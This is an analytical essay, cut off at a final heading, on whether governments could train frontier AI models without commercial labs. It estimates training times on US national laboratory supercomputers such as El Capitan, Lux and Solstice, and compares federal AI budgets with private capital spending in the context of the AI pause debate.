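# Could governments build frontier AI without the commercial labs?

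## What a frontier model takes, and what "without the labs" means

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capabilities are at or near the highest reached by a given date. A few commercial labs (private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek) train nearly all of them. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that the state, by contrast, was heavily involved in the history of nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications. Could governments now train these models themselves, in their own laboratories and, if they wished, in secret?

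The answer matters to the debate over slowing AI down. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceXAI all backed some kind of slowdown but did not agree on how to bring one about, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). A long-standing objection is that restrictions would bind the companies while governments continued in secret. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay from when GPT-4 was the leading model, made an early version of this objection. It argued that the economic and military gains from advanced AI are so large that a government would refuse a treaty, or sign one and continue covertly. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) adds that even with reliable detection, the governments that complied could not force a large, unwilling state to stop. Jason Matheny,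 head of the research organisation RAND, similarly told the US Senate in April 2023 that a verifiable international pause would be very difficult to broker, according to Gizmodo's *Military Tech Execs Tell Congress an AI Pause Is 'Close to Impossible'*.

In *Mitigating pause failures*, the campaign group PauseAI acknowledges that its proposed pause could fail if a rogue state developed AI in secret, but says inspectors could find large AI projects by tracking chip sales.

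Both sides argue about motive and detection but say little about capacity, which I think is the least examined part of the claim. A government may have every reason to continue and still lack the machines or the people. The usual comparison with nuclear weapons makes this easy to miss. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that four countries have acquired the bomb since the non-proliferation treaty, so a treaty on AI would do no better, but those countries built their weapons in programs that governments already ran. Barnett and Scher (2025), who favour an international halt, treat the matter as unsettled in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Their open research questions include how long a given actor would need to make AI chips at home, build a data center or reach a particular level of capability. Whether restricted development would move into secret programs depends first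 on capacity, though also on politics and verification.

### The inputs and who supplies them

Building a frontier model takes accelerators, electricity, money, skilled people, data and know-how. *AI in 2030*, a report by the research organisation Epoch AI that Google DeepMind commissioned, uses a slightly different list: compute, investment, data, hardware and energy. Its forecasts leave out people, which is reasonable when forecasting for companies that already employ them, but a state starting its own program cannot assume it has them.

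**Accelerators** are chips built for AI calculations. Nvidia designs the best-known ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. The labs often do not own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch counts chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same computing power. Its median estimates for December 2025 are 1.7 million for OpenAI and 1.2 million for Anthropic, both with wide margins of error.

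**Electricity** comes from the grid or from on-site generators. OpenAI reported that its computing capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later.

**Money** comes from investors, customers and the cloud companies that build the data centers. Epoch AI, using press reports of Anthropic's year-end projections, puts the company's total 2025 expenses at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models.

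**Skilled people** are the researchers and engineers who have trained large models before. Most of those with frontier experience work for the labs, so a government has to hire them, borrow them or train its own.

Much of the **data** is public text, which is open to everyone. Epoch thinks developers could plausibly exhaust that text before 2027. Synthetic data and specialist collections would then matter more. Governments hold some data that companies normally can't see.

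**Know-how** means knowing which training recipe will work before paying for a large training run, and it is the input a government would find hardest to buy. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explains in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that labs run many experiments first so that the large run succeeds. According to the same article, xAI, Elon Musk's company (now SpaceXAI), pretrained Grok 4 on more data than had been used for any other model to date, but assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that the other labs had. A state that matched the labs only in machines could end up in the same position, or a worse one.

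### How long a training run takes

The time for a run follows from four quantities:

T = C / (N × p × u)

T is the training time in seconds. C is the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. N is the number of chips working together, p is the peak number of operations each chip can perform per second, and u is the share of that peak the cluster achieves in practice. This share is always below one because chips wait for data from each other and hardware fails. The value of p should be the chip's speed at the low precision used for AI training. Rankings of scientific supercomputers use 64-bit speed, which is far lower on the same chip.

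Grok 4 is the best example to work through. In September 2025, its training run was the largest Epoch AI had estimated, at about 5×10^26 FLOP (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, 2025). Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run in July 2026.

For N, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, put xAI's first large cluster at roughly 200,000 H100 and H200 chips, plus about 30,000 newer ones, which the sum below leaves out. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 low-precision operations a second. For u, Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours. At full speed that many hours would yield about 8.9×10^26 operations, so a total of 5×10^26 implies that the chips ran at about 56.5% of peak. Then:

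T = 5×10^26 / (200,000 × 10^15 × 0.565) ≈ 4.4 million seconds, or about 51 days.

That is close to the two months that *AI in 2030* gives as typical of recent frontier runs. It is not an independent check, because Epoch worked from known details of Grok 3 and assumptions about how far xAI scaled up, and the 56.5% is one of Epoch's estimates divided by another. If the cluster had run at only 30% of peak, the same run would have taken 96 days.

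Epoch also estimates that the run cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The cost works out to about $2 per chip-hour and covers only seven weeks' use of the chips. A government that wants its own cluster would have to pay far more to buy one.

The same formula gives the number of chips a state would need. With 10,000 H100s and the same efficiency, a run the size of Grok 4's would take about 2.8 years. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who started later with better chips and methods could finish first. A nine-month run of this size needs about 37,000 H100s, and a two-month run about 168,000. A government can ignore the economics, but its model will still be late. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend held, a frontier model a year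 after Grok 4 would need about 2.5×10^27 FLOP, or more than eight months on the same 200,000 chips.

Nobody outside the labs knows whether the leading models have kept to that trend. There appears to be no public estimate of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026, and the figures for earlier ones are uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4 took 1.5×10^26 FLOP to train, but it labels the figure "speculative" and gives a range from 5×10^25 to 2×10^26. Grok 4 is therefore a reference run with known dimensions, but matching the frontier today may take a much larger one.

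The final training run accounts for less than half of a company's R&D compute spending. According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), the rest goes to experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, tests of ideas that may be dropped, and whole models that the company never releases. If the final run is under half of the total, a program to build a model on Grok 4's scale would need more than 490 million H100-hours in total. The ratio describes companies developing several models at once, so it is only a rough guide to a single project.

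A latecomer could skip only some of the experiments by copying, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Even a company that understood a rival's innovations on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would keep advancing during that time. Two Chinese followers, MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

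### Classified, national laboratory, air-gapped

A government classifies information when it judges that disclosure would harm national security. By law, only people who have a security clearance and need the information for their work may see it. A clearance is official permission granted after an investigation. In a classified program, the work is secret, and sometimes its existence is too. AI complicates these restrictions because a model trained on secret reports might repeat them to a user who is not allowed to see them, a risk that experts raise in Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole modelli AI addestrati con dati militari*.

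A national laboratory is a state-owned research centre. In the United States, a contractor usually runs it for the Department of Energy. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia do the research behind the country's nuclear weapons and answer to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of that department. Much of the work at other national laboratories is open.

An air-gapped computer has no physical connection to the internet or other outside networks. Punto Informatico notes that the Pentagon systems that run commercial models do not reach the internet. A classified network can still connect several sites, so cleared staff in another state may be able to use a machine that is closed to everyone else. Training does not need the internet once the data is inside, but isolation makes supporting work, such as software updates and help from outside engineers, less convenient.

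### Four degrees of independence

"Without the labs" can describe several arrangements, which differ in who trains the model and in what the state brings.

| Arrangement | Who trains the model | What the state supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | A commercial lab | Money and users |
| Hosting | A commercial lab, whose model and sometimes staff work inside a state facility | The site, the machine, perhaps secret data |
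| State training | A state team | Staff, money and a cluster of bought chips |
| Full ownership | A state team | All of that, plus the design and manufacture of the chips |

The question of whether governments could build frontier AI is mainly about hosting and state training, because buying involves no building and full ownership is a much longer project that few states could begin.

The Pentagon is an example of a government buying AI. At the end of August 2026, after months of security testing, it added an OpenAI product to the AI tools it approves for unclassified work (Tucker 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The tools are on a platform called GenAI.mil, which had previously offered Google's Gemini (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). About 1.7 million people actively use the platform, according to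 TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'*, and the new tools are adapted versions of commercial models. The Pentagon can switch suppliers, but it has no way to produce the next model if all of them stop.

At Los Alamos, for example, the government hosts an OpenAI model on a computer and network that the government controls. Under a January 2025 agreement, Los Alamos National Laboratory was to move its Venado supercomputer to a classified network it shares with Livermore and Sandia. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*, OpenAI said it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on the machine. NNSA (2025) announced in August that the models were running, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified the model as o3.

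A Pentagon plan that became public in March 2026 would go further. Companies would train military versions of their models on classified data in accredited data centers, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which cites an MIT Technology Review report sourced to a US defense official. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. This is additional training of an existing model, which requires far fewer resources than building one from scratch.

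Hosting a lab's model would not be enough if a ban closed the labs, as the migration claim supposes. Los Alamos might keep its copy of o3, but it would have no successor to install. To build one, the government would have to bring in the labs' people and methods. Hastings-Woodhouse sees a possible legal route in the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel companies to accept national defense contracts and lets it control the distribution of essential supplies. A government that used the act to claim enough of the country's computing power could in effect ban frontier training anywhere else. She adds that it is contested whether this is feasible, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

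The United Arab Emirates has tried state-backed training through the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI tools. David Bellamy, a research scientist there, told NPR that the institute's model is about six months behind the most advanced models of OpenAI and Anthropic. If he is right, a small, rich country has come surprisingly close. But Bellamy works for the institute and was arguing against a freeze that would lock in the gap, and NPR cites no test to support his estimate. The institute is also weak evidence of how a secret program would do, because it shares its work openly.

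No state is publicly known to have trained a frontier model on accelerators it designed and manufactured itself. OpenAI and Anthropic don't have full ownership either, since they rent most of their chips from companies that depend on outside factories. A government that bought its chips could do without the commercial labs and still rely on Nvidia and TSMC.

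## Supercomputers at the US national laboratories

The Department of Energy has the largest publicly known US government computers, and a government team trying to train a frontier model would probably start with them. Intelligence agencies have their own computers but keep the sizes secret, so any public total of government computing power is a minimum.

The department bought its biggest existing machines mainly to simulate physics. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore, models nuclear weapons so the country can maintain them without test explosions. Frontier, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and Aurora, at Argonne near Chicago, serve scientists who apply for time on them. Its newer orders are as much for AI as for simulation. Several belong to the Genesis Mission, the department's program to speed up research with AI.

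| Machine | Laboratory | Accelerators | Power | Status | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore | about 45,000 AMD MI300A | about 30 MW | running | nuclear weapons (classified) |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | about 38,000 AMD MI250X | about 25 MW | running | open science |
| Aurora | Argonne | about 64,000 Intel Max | about 39 MW | running | open science |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | about 4,030 AMD MI355X | – | opened November 2026 | Genesis Mission and paying users |
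| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | – | late | Genesis Mission |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia | 200 MW | no date | Genesis Mission |
| Doudna | Lawrence Berkeley | Nvidia Vera Rubin | – | due mid-2027 | open science |
| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin | – | due 2027 and 2028 | weapons work (Mission), open research (Vision) |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X | – | due 2028 | open science |

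A dash means there is no firm public figure. The El Capitan count is its 64-bit peak of 2,746 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop), as given in HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer*, divided by 61.3 teraflops, AMD's rating for one MI300A. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) uses the same method for Lux and gets 4,030 chips, in 504 servers of eight.

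Vera Rubin is Nvidia's successor to Blackwell. NVIDIA (2026) says Dell will build Doudna on it, and NNSA has chosen HPE to build Mission and Vision (NNSA, 2026). Of the machines in the table, only El Capitan and Mission are for classified work. The big AI machines on order are for open facilities, so a secret program would have to close them to their existing users before using them.

### Equinox and Solstice

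In October 2025 the US Department of Energy, Nvidia and Oracle announced two AI machines for Argonne. Construction of one, Equinox, would start immediately, with delivery in 2026, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*. ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* put delivery in the first half of that year.

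Equinox appears to have missed its target date. At the end of June 2026, Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both machines as "in the planning stages". *Energy Secretary and NVIDIA Exec Detail 'Genesis Mission'* described Equinox as "already coming online", but it is the only contrary account and is a rewritten copy of an Nvidia blog post. In mid-November, Oak Ridge described Lux as the first major addition to the department's computing for Genesis, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). That description would be odd if Equinox's 10,000 Blackwell chips were already in use at Argonne. Equinox was therefore probably not in service by then, although Argonne may have installed part of it.

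Solstice has a site on the Argonne campus but no published completion date. Lockwood, whose website catalogues supercomputers, asked who would pay for it in his notes on the original announcement, and Argonne still seems to be looking for someone. In July 2026 the laboratory asked companies and universities how they might build, finance and use a center with 100,000 GPUs, for which Nvidia had agreed to supply the chips as "anchor partner" (Smith, 2026, *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*). Argonne wants to avoid most use of taxpayers' money and estimates that the center needs $6 billion or more in private investment in the first 18 months, according to Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026). Neither article mentions Solstice by name, but the size and site match, so this is very likely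 the same project.

Even the choice of chip is uncertain. The original plan was for Blackwell, but the copied Nvidia post lists 100,000 Vera Rubin chips. A switch would be plausible for a machine this late, though the source is weak.

### Why the TOP500 rank misleads

The TOP500 ranks supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve a very large system of linear equations. The test, Linpack, uses 64-bit numbers, which carry about sixteen significant digits. Physics simulations need that precision because small rounding errors can grow over many steps. Neural networks tolerate much lower precision, so developers train them in 16-bit and increasingly in 8-bit formats. Chips built for AI run far faster in those formats.

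Lux entered the November 2026 list at No. 14 with 220.79 petaflops, about a sixth of Frontier's score. Its theoretical peak is 317 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, 20 exaflops in 8-bit and 40 exaflops in 4-bit, according to Oak Ridge figures reported by TechRadar. In 16-bit arithmetic, which both machines can do, Lux peaks at about 10 exaflops and Frontier at about 15. Lux thus has about two-thirds of Frontier's speed for AI, with roughly a tenth as many chips.

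No single conversion factor would correct the list, either, because Lux is about 63 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 64-bit, while El Capitan is only about 32 times as fast.

Most private AI clusters are missing from the TOP500 list. Owners must submit a Linpack result to enter, and a company has little reason to interrupt paid work to get one. Microsoft's Eagle is the only machine belonging to a cloud company in the November top ten, which Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) reproduces. According to NVIDIA, OpenAI has trained and served its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on a cluster of more than 100,000 Blackwell chips in Abilene, Texas. That cluster is not in the top ten. The November list had the fewest new systems in 33 years, which Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, attributes to AI data centers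 absorbing the new hardware.

### Converting the machines to H100-equivalents

A machine's size in H100-equivalents is the combined 16-bit speed of its chips divided by that of one H100, about 10^15 operations a second. El Capitan's MI300A chip is almost exactly one H100-equivalent. Nvidia's Blackwell and the MI355X in Lux are each about 2.5.

The makers' headline figures can overstate the speed available for training. Nvidia advertises 2,200 exaflops for Equinox and Solstice together, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* identifies as a 4-bit figure. That is 20 petaflops a chip, Nvidia's rating for a Blackwell when half the numbers in a calculation are zero and the chip skips them. Ordinary training cannot rely on having so many zeros to skip. In 8-bit arithmetic without this shortcut, a Blackwell reaches about 5 petaflops, so the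 pair would peak at about 550 exaflops, a quarter of the advertised number.

| Machine | Low-precision peak | H100-equivalents | Time for a run the size of Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 88 exaflops (8-bit) | 44,000 | 5½ to 8 months |
| Frontier | 15 exaflops (16-bit) | 15,000 | about 2 years |
| Aurora | 32 exaflops (16-bit) | 32,000 | about 11 months |
| Lux | 20 exaflops (8-bit) | 10,000 | 2 to 2.8 years |
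| Equinox | 50 exaflops (8-bit) | 25,000 | 9½ to 13½ months |
| Solstice (if Blackwell) | 500 exaflops (8-bit) | 250,000 | 4 to 6 weeks |

These estimates multiply each machine's chip count by the rated speed of its chips, and Aurora's is the roughest. They leave out Doudna, Discovery and the new Los Alamos machines because no chip counts were available for them.

### The reference run on a government machine

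The last column applies the training-time formula to Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP. For Lux, the peak speed of the whole machine (N × p) is 20 exaflops. At 40% utilization:

T = 5×10^26 / (20×10^18 × 0.4) = 6.25×10^7 seconds, or about two years.

The government controls only half of Lux's hours, so the run would take about four years on its share. Even that may be too short, because the estimate assumes 40% of the 8-bit peak. That equals 80% of the 16-bit peak, well above the 56.5% estimated for xAI's cluster. At xAI's efficiency, Lux would need 2.8 years (the longer time in the table), or more than five on the government's half. Frontier and Aurora have only one figure each because their chips have no 8-bit floating-point mode.

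El Capitan does much better:

T = 5×10^26 / (88×10^18 × 0.4) = 1.4×10^7 seconds, or about five and a half months.

The US government already has one machine, in a classified facility, that could on paper repeat Grok 4's training run. At xAI's efficiency, the run would take nearly eight months, which is within Epoch AI's nine-month limit for a worthwhile run.

In practice, Livermore would have to stop weapons simulation during training, and its engineers would have to get chips and a network designed for physics to train a model as efficiently as a cluster designed for AI. Experiments before the final run would more than double the time needed. If training compute has kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, training a model at the 2026 frontier would occupy all of El Capitan for more than two years.

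Solstice is the only machine on the list that would change this. With Blackwell chips:

T = 5×10^26 / (500×10^18 × 0.4) = 2.5×10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

A run five times larger would take five to seven months. If Argonne gets Vera Rubin chips, the reference run would take about nine days, based on the 8-bit speed TechSpot gives for a rack of them. But OpenAI was already using a cluster of about Solstice's planned size while Argonne was still asking who might pay for one.

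### The public share of AI computing

Governments and universities used to own most of the world's AI supercomputers. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues (2025) assembled data on about 500 of them and found that companies' share of the combined performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, with the rest in public or mixed ownership. El Capitan, the largest public machine, had about 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus, the cluster behind Grok 4.

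The dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's total. Companies publicize their machines less often than laboratories and universities do, so the private share may well be higher than the dataset shows.

There does not seem to be a newer worldwide split, but the figures above allow a rough comparison for the United States. El Capitan, Frontier, Aurora and Lux add up to about 100,000 H100-equivalents, about 6% of the 1.7 million that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI alone in December 2025.

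### Co-investment

The department now shares its supercomputers with their suppliers to get the machines faster and with less public money. Under this model, which the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility describes as "shared investments and shared computing power", a vendor covers part of the cost and receives part of the machine's time.

Lux is the first of the Genesis machines to open under this arrangement. AMD supplied most of the hardware and some of the funding, and HPE contributed $37 million in kind. The machine delivers 3.5 million node-hours a year (one node-hour is one eight-chip server running for an hour). Half of them go to Genesis projects. Oak Ridge sells the rest for proprietary work, with a minimum purchase of 175,000 node-hours every six months, so each customer must buy at least a fifth of that half. TechRadar reports that AMD will use some of those hours for its own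 testing and plans to offer others to partners. The Vanguard USA reports that this half is available to AMD.

This arrangement produced a machine quickly, but the department gave up control over half of the machine's computing hours. Lux opened a little over a year after its announcement, despite slipping from early 2026 to November. Whether the department could take those hours back in an emergency depends on contract terms that do not appear to be public.

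Argonne's plan relies even more heavily on private money, and its request also invites organizations to reserve computing time at the center. If Solstice's investors took half of its hours, as on Lux, a run five times the size of Grok 4's would take roughly ten to thirteen months instead of five to seven. Private funding would also make it harder to move AI development into government during a ban. Investors would presumably put billions into Solstice because they expect to use it or sell time on it, and a ban on commercial frontier training would remove part of that reason. The government would then have to fund the machine itself or go without it.

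### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. According to Tom's Hardware, the order calls for large models trained on federal research data, known as scientific foundation models, and for AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of research. The aim is to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

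The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission works through a consortium and a shared computing platform. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) counts more than 340 consortium members, including 157 companies, 142 universities and 16 national laboratories. By November 2026 the department had started 297 projects, and partners had promised $2.5 billion in computing and technology, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026).

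The platform, officially called the American Science and Security Platform, is meant to link the department's supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets, according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025). Officials showed a version of it in a pre-recorded video in July 2026, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. Researchers sign in through their own institution, choose a model and generate a key, a code that lets their software call the model. The platform's Model Access Gateway supplies the models and offers frontier models, so it is largely another way for the government to buy commercial AI, like the Pentagon's GenAI.mil. Microsoft is also contributing access to commercial services, in the form of $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years.

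The October 2025 announcement promised that scientists would use Equinox and Solstice to train "new frontier models and reasoning models for open science". So far the work on Lux is narrower: designing fusion power plants, building specialist models for materials and manufacturing, and forecasting river flows in the Tennessee Valley.

Official names are a poor guide to these ambitions. The department now says "Super Intelligence", or SI, where it used to say AI, so AMD markets Lux as an "SI + HPC" (high-performance computing) supercomputer. The term usually means a system far more capable than any human, but the department's use of it also covers river forecasts.

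## Government AI budgets against private spending

A Senate draft would give the entire Genesis Mission about $468 million for the 2027 fiscal year, which began on October 1, 2026. That is less than a tenth of the private investment that Argonne is seeking for its AI center. The table compares the main US government figures with the capital spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta. As of early December 2026, Congress had not settled any of the 2027 amounts.

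| Money | Amount | Year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian AI research (nearest figure) | over $5 billion | committed by November 2026 | about 15 agencies' commitments to Genesis |
| Genesis, White House request | $1.2 billion | fiscal 2027 | the Department of Energy's AI and quantum office; both chambers rejected it |
| Genesis, Senate draft | about $468 million | fiscal 2027 | ceiling for Genesis work in three Department of Energy offices |
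| Genesis, industry pledges | $2.5 billion | pledged by November 2026 | computing, model access and similar contributions |
| Pentagon, AI and joint command systems | $58.5 billion | fiscal 2027 request | includes $46 billion, over several years, for AI data centers and chips |
| Pentagon, autonomous warfare group | $54.6 billion | fiscal 2027 request | drones and other autonomous systems |
| Intelligence, appropriated | $109 billion | fiscal 2026 | all national and military intelligence; the AI share is secret |
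| Intelligence, requested | $131.9 billion | fiscal 2027 | the same |
| Four companies' capex | $720–740 billion | calendar 2026 plans | data centers, chips and other long-lived assets, worldwide |

The last row is far larger than the others, but most of that money has little to do with training frontier models.

### How much private spending goes to frontier training

In January the four companies planned to spend about $640 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). By July the plans had reached $720–745 billion. The October range is slightly lower because Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion after other companies were late delivering capacity. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), on a German investor site, lists plans worth about $243 billion more for Oracle, SpaceX, CoreWeave and Nebius, though the plans cover different periods and SpaceX's presumably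 include spending on rockets.

The companies build all over the world, mostly for paying customers. Amazon's total includes warehouses. In the third quarter of 2026, AI services made up about a third of the $167.7 billion cloud market, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). AI probably takes a larger share of new construction than of current revenue, but the companies will use many of the new chips only to answer customers' requests, not to train frontier models.

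No company publishes the part that goes to frontier training, so any figure is a rough estimate. One way to get there starts from Epoch AI's chip counts, which gave OpenAI and Anthropic a combined 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At the $2 per chip-hour implied by the Grok 4 estimate, a year's use of all of them costs:

2.9 million × 8,760 hours × $2 ≈ $51 billion

If half of that goes to research and training (training took about 42% of Anthropic's total expenses in 2025), it comes to about $15 billion a year for OpenAI and $10 billion for Anthropic. If Google, Meta and SpaceXAI each spent the average of those two, the five together would spend about $64 billion, or 9% of the four companies' capex. If the labs' chip stocks were twice as large on average during 2026, the share would be about 17%. The comparison is loose because it sets the cost of using chips against the cost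 of buying them. Still, a government that wanted to match one leading lab would need roughly $15–30 billion a year for computing, a small fraction of the four companies' $730 billion capex.

### What the government money buys

Civilian AI research is spread across many agencies' budgets. The closest figure to a current total is the more than $5 billion that about 15 agencies have committed to the Genesis Mission, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Some of that may go to quantum technology, which the mission also covers. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told FedScoop that "we are limited by funding".

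The industry pledges would not fill that gap, because they mostly consist of AI tools and computing credits. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million of the $2.4 billion that the White House announced in October (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). The Department of Energy spends its own money on science, and in October it awarded $159 million to 12 projects, including a simulation of a fusion device and a larger database of RNA structures (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*).

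Only the Pentagon has published a budget request large enough to pay for frontier training. It asks for $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems, of which $46 billion would go to a "sovereign AI arsenal", according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*. (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department.) The $46 billion would pay for government-owned data centers at several sites, secure enough for highly classified intelligence, and a first fleet of GPUs and AI supercomputers to go in them.

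DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* puts the whole plan's cost at $29.5 billion. RIA Novosti's *Пентагон запрашивает средства на создание единой ИИ-инфраструктуры*, based on the same budget, assigns that sum to chips and supercomputers alone and lists another $12.3 billion for data centers and $4.2 billion for related equipment. The three parts add up to exactly $46 billion, so RIA Novosti's breakdown is probably right.

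The AI Arsenal would therefore cost about three times OpenAI's estimated yearly spending on research and training. But the Pentagon might not use it for training. An official told DefenseScoop that the new infrastructure would support the growth and deployment of AI across the government, which sounds more like running existing models than training new ones, though the same chips could do either.

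The Pentagon wants even more for drones, seeking $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group, which began with $225 million, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*. The AI Arsenal and this group add up to nearly all of the $102.5 billion for next-generation technology and autonomy in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026).

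Both depend on a law that Congress has not passed. They are part of a $350 billion request for mandatory funding, money provided outside the annual spending bills. The administration counted on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget laws by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. By early summer, senior Republican appropriators had dismissed the idea of another such bill (Lackey, 2026, *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*). In mid-October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still seeking $50 billion for autonomous systems through reconciliation (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). Democrats then won the midterm elections and will control Congress from January, so Republicans will no longer be able to pass such a bill on their own.

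The Senate's defense bill moves nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion in one-time requests into the regular budget, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. That includes $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile shield. It is unclear whether any of the money would go to the AI Arsenal, which is still only a proposal.

The intelligence budget is the hardest to judge because officials release only the totals, and the law requires little more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Congress appropriated $78.1 billion for the national program in 2026 (ExecutiveGov, *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*) and $30.9 billion for the military one. The requests for 2027 are $81.9 billion and $50 billion. This money also pays for satellites, agents and analysts. The $19 billion increase in the military request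 is large enough to pay for a serious training program, but nothing public suggests that it would.

### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about 0.4% of US GDP in its peak year. NASA spent about 0.8% at the height of the Apollo Moon program. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) convert these shares to about $122 billion and $244 billion a year in mid-2025.

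The economy has grown since. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts a defense budget of $1.07 trillion at 3.22% of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $33 trillion. The table uses that figure throughout.

| Spending | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis, Senate draft | $0.47 billion | 0.001% |
| AI Arsenal, if spent in one year | $46 billion | 0.14% |
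| Five labs' research and training (rough estimate) | $64 billion | 0.2% |
| Manhattan Project's peak share | $133 billion | 0.4% |
| Apollo's peak share | $266 billion | 0.8% |
| Four companies' capex | $730 billion | 2.2% |

Berg and Ho's assumptions show what the historical shares would buy. They take 80% of the money for hardware and a price of 2.2×10^10 16-bit operations a second per dollar. Training in 8-bit doubles the speed, and the cluster achieves 40% of its peak for 100 days (8.64×10^6 seconds). A single year at the Manhattan Project's share then gives:

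0.8 × 122×10^9 × 2.2×10^10 × 2 × 0.4 × 8.64×10^6 ≈ 1.5×10^28 FLOP

That is about 30 times Grok 4's training compute. Three years of spending at Apollo's share would buy 1.2×10^29 FLOP, or about 240 times Grok 4's training compute, if compute per dollar rose 30% each year. At the same mid-2025 price, the AI Arsenal's $29.5 billion for chips would buy roughly 650,000 H100-equivalents.

Berg and Ho assume ample money and political support, so their calculation does not show that Congress would provide either. They also assume the chips are available, though private buyers want the same ones. A few years ago, an Apollo-sized program would have been enormous compared with the AI industry. Amazon alone plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, which is a much larger share of GDP than the Manhattan Project's and not far below Apollo's. A government program, however, would not need capacity to serve customers.

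### How public money moves

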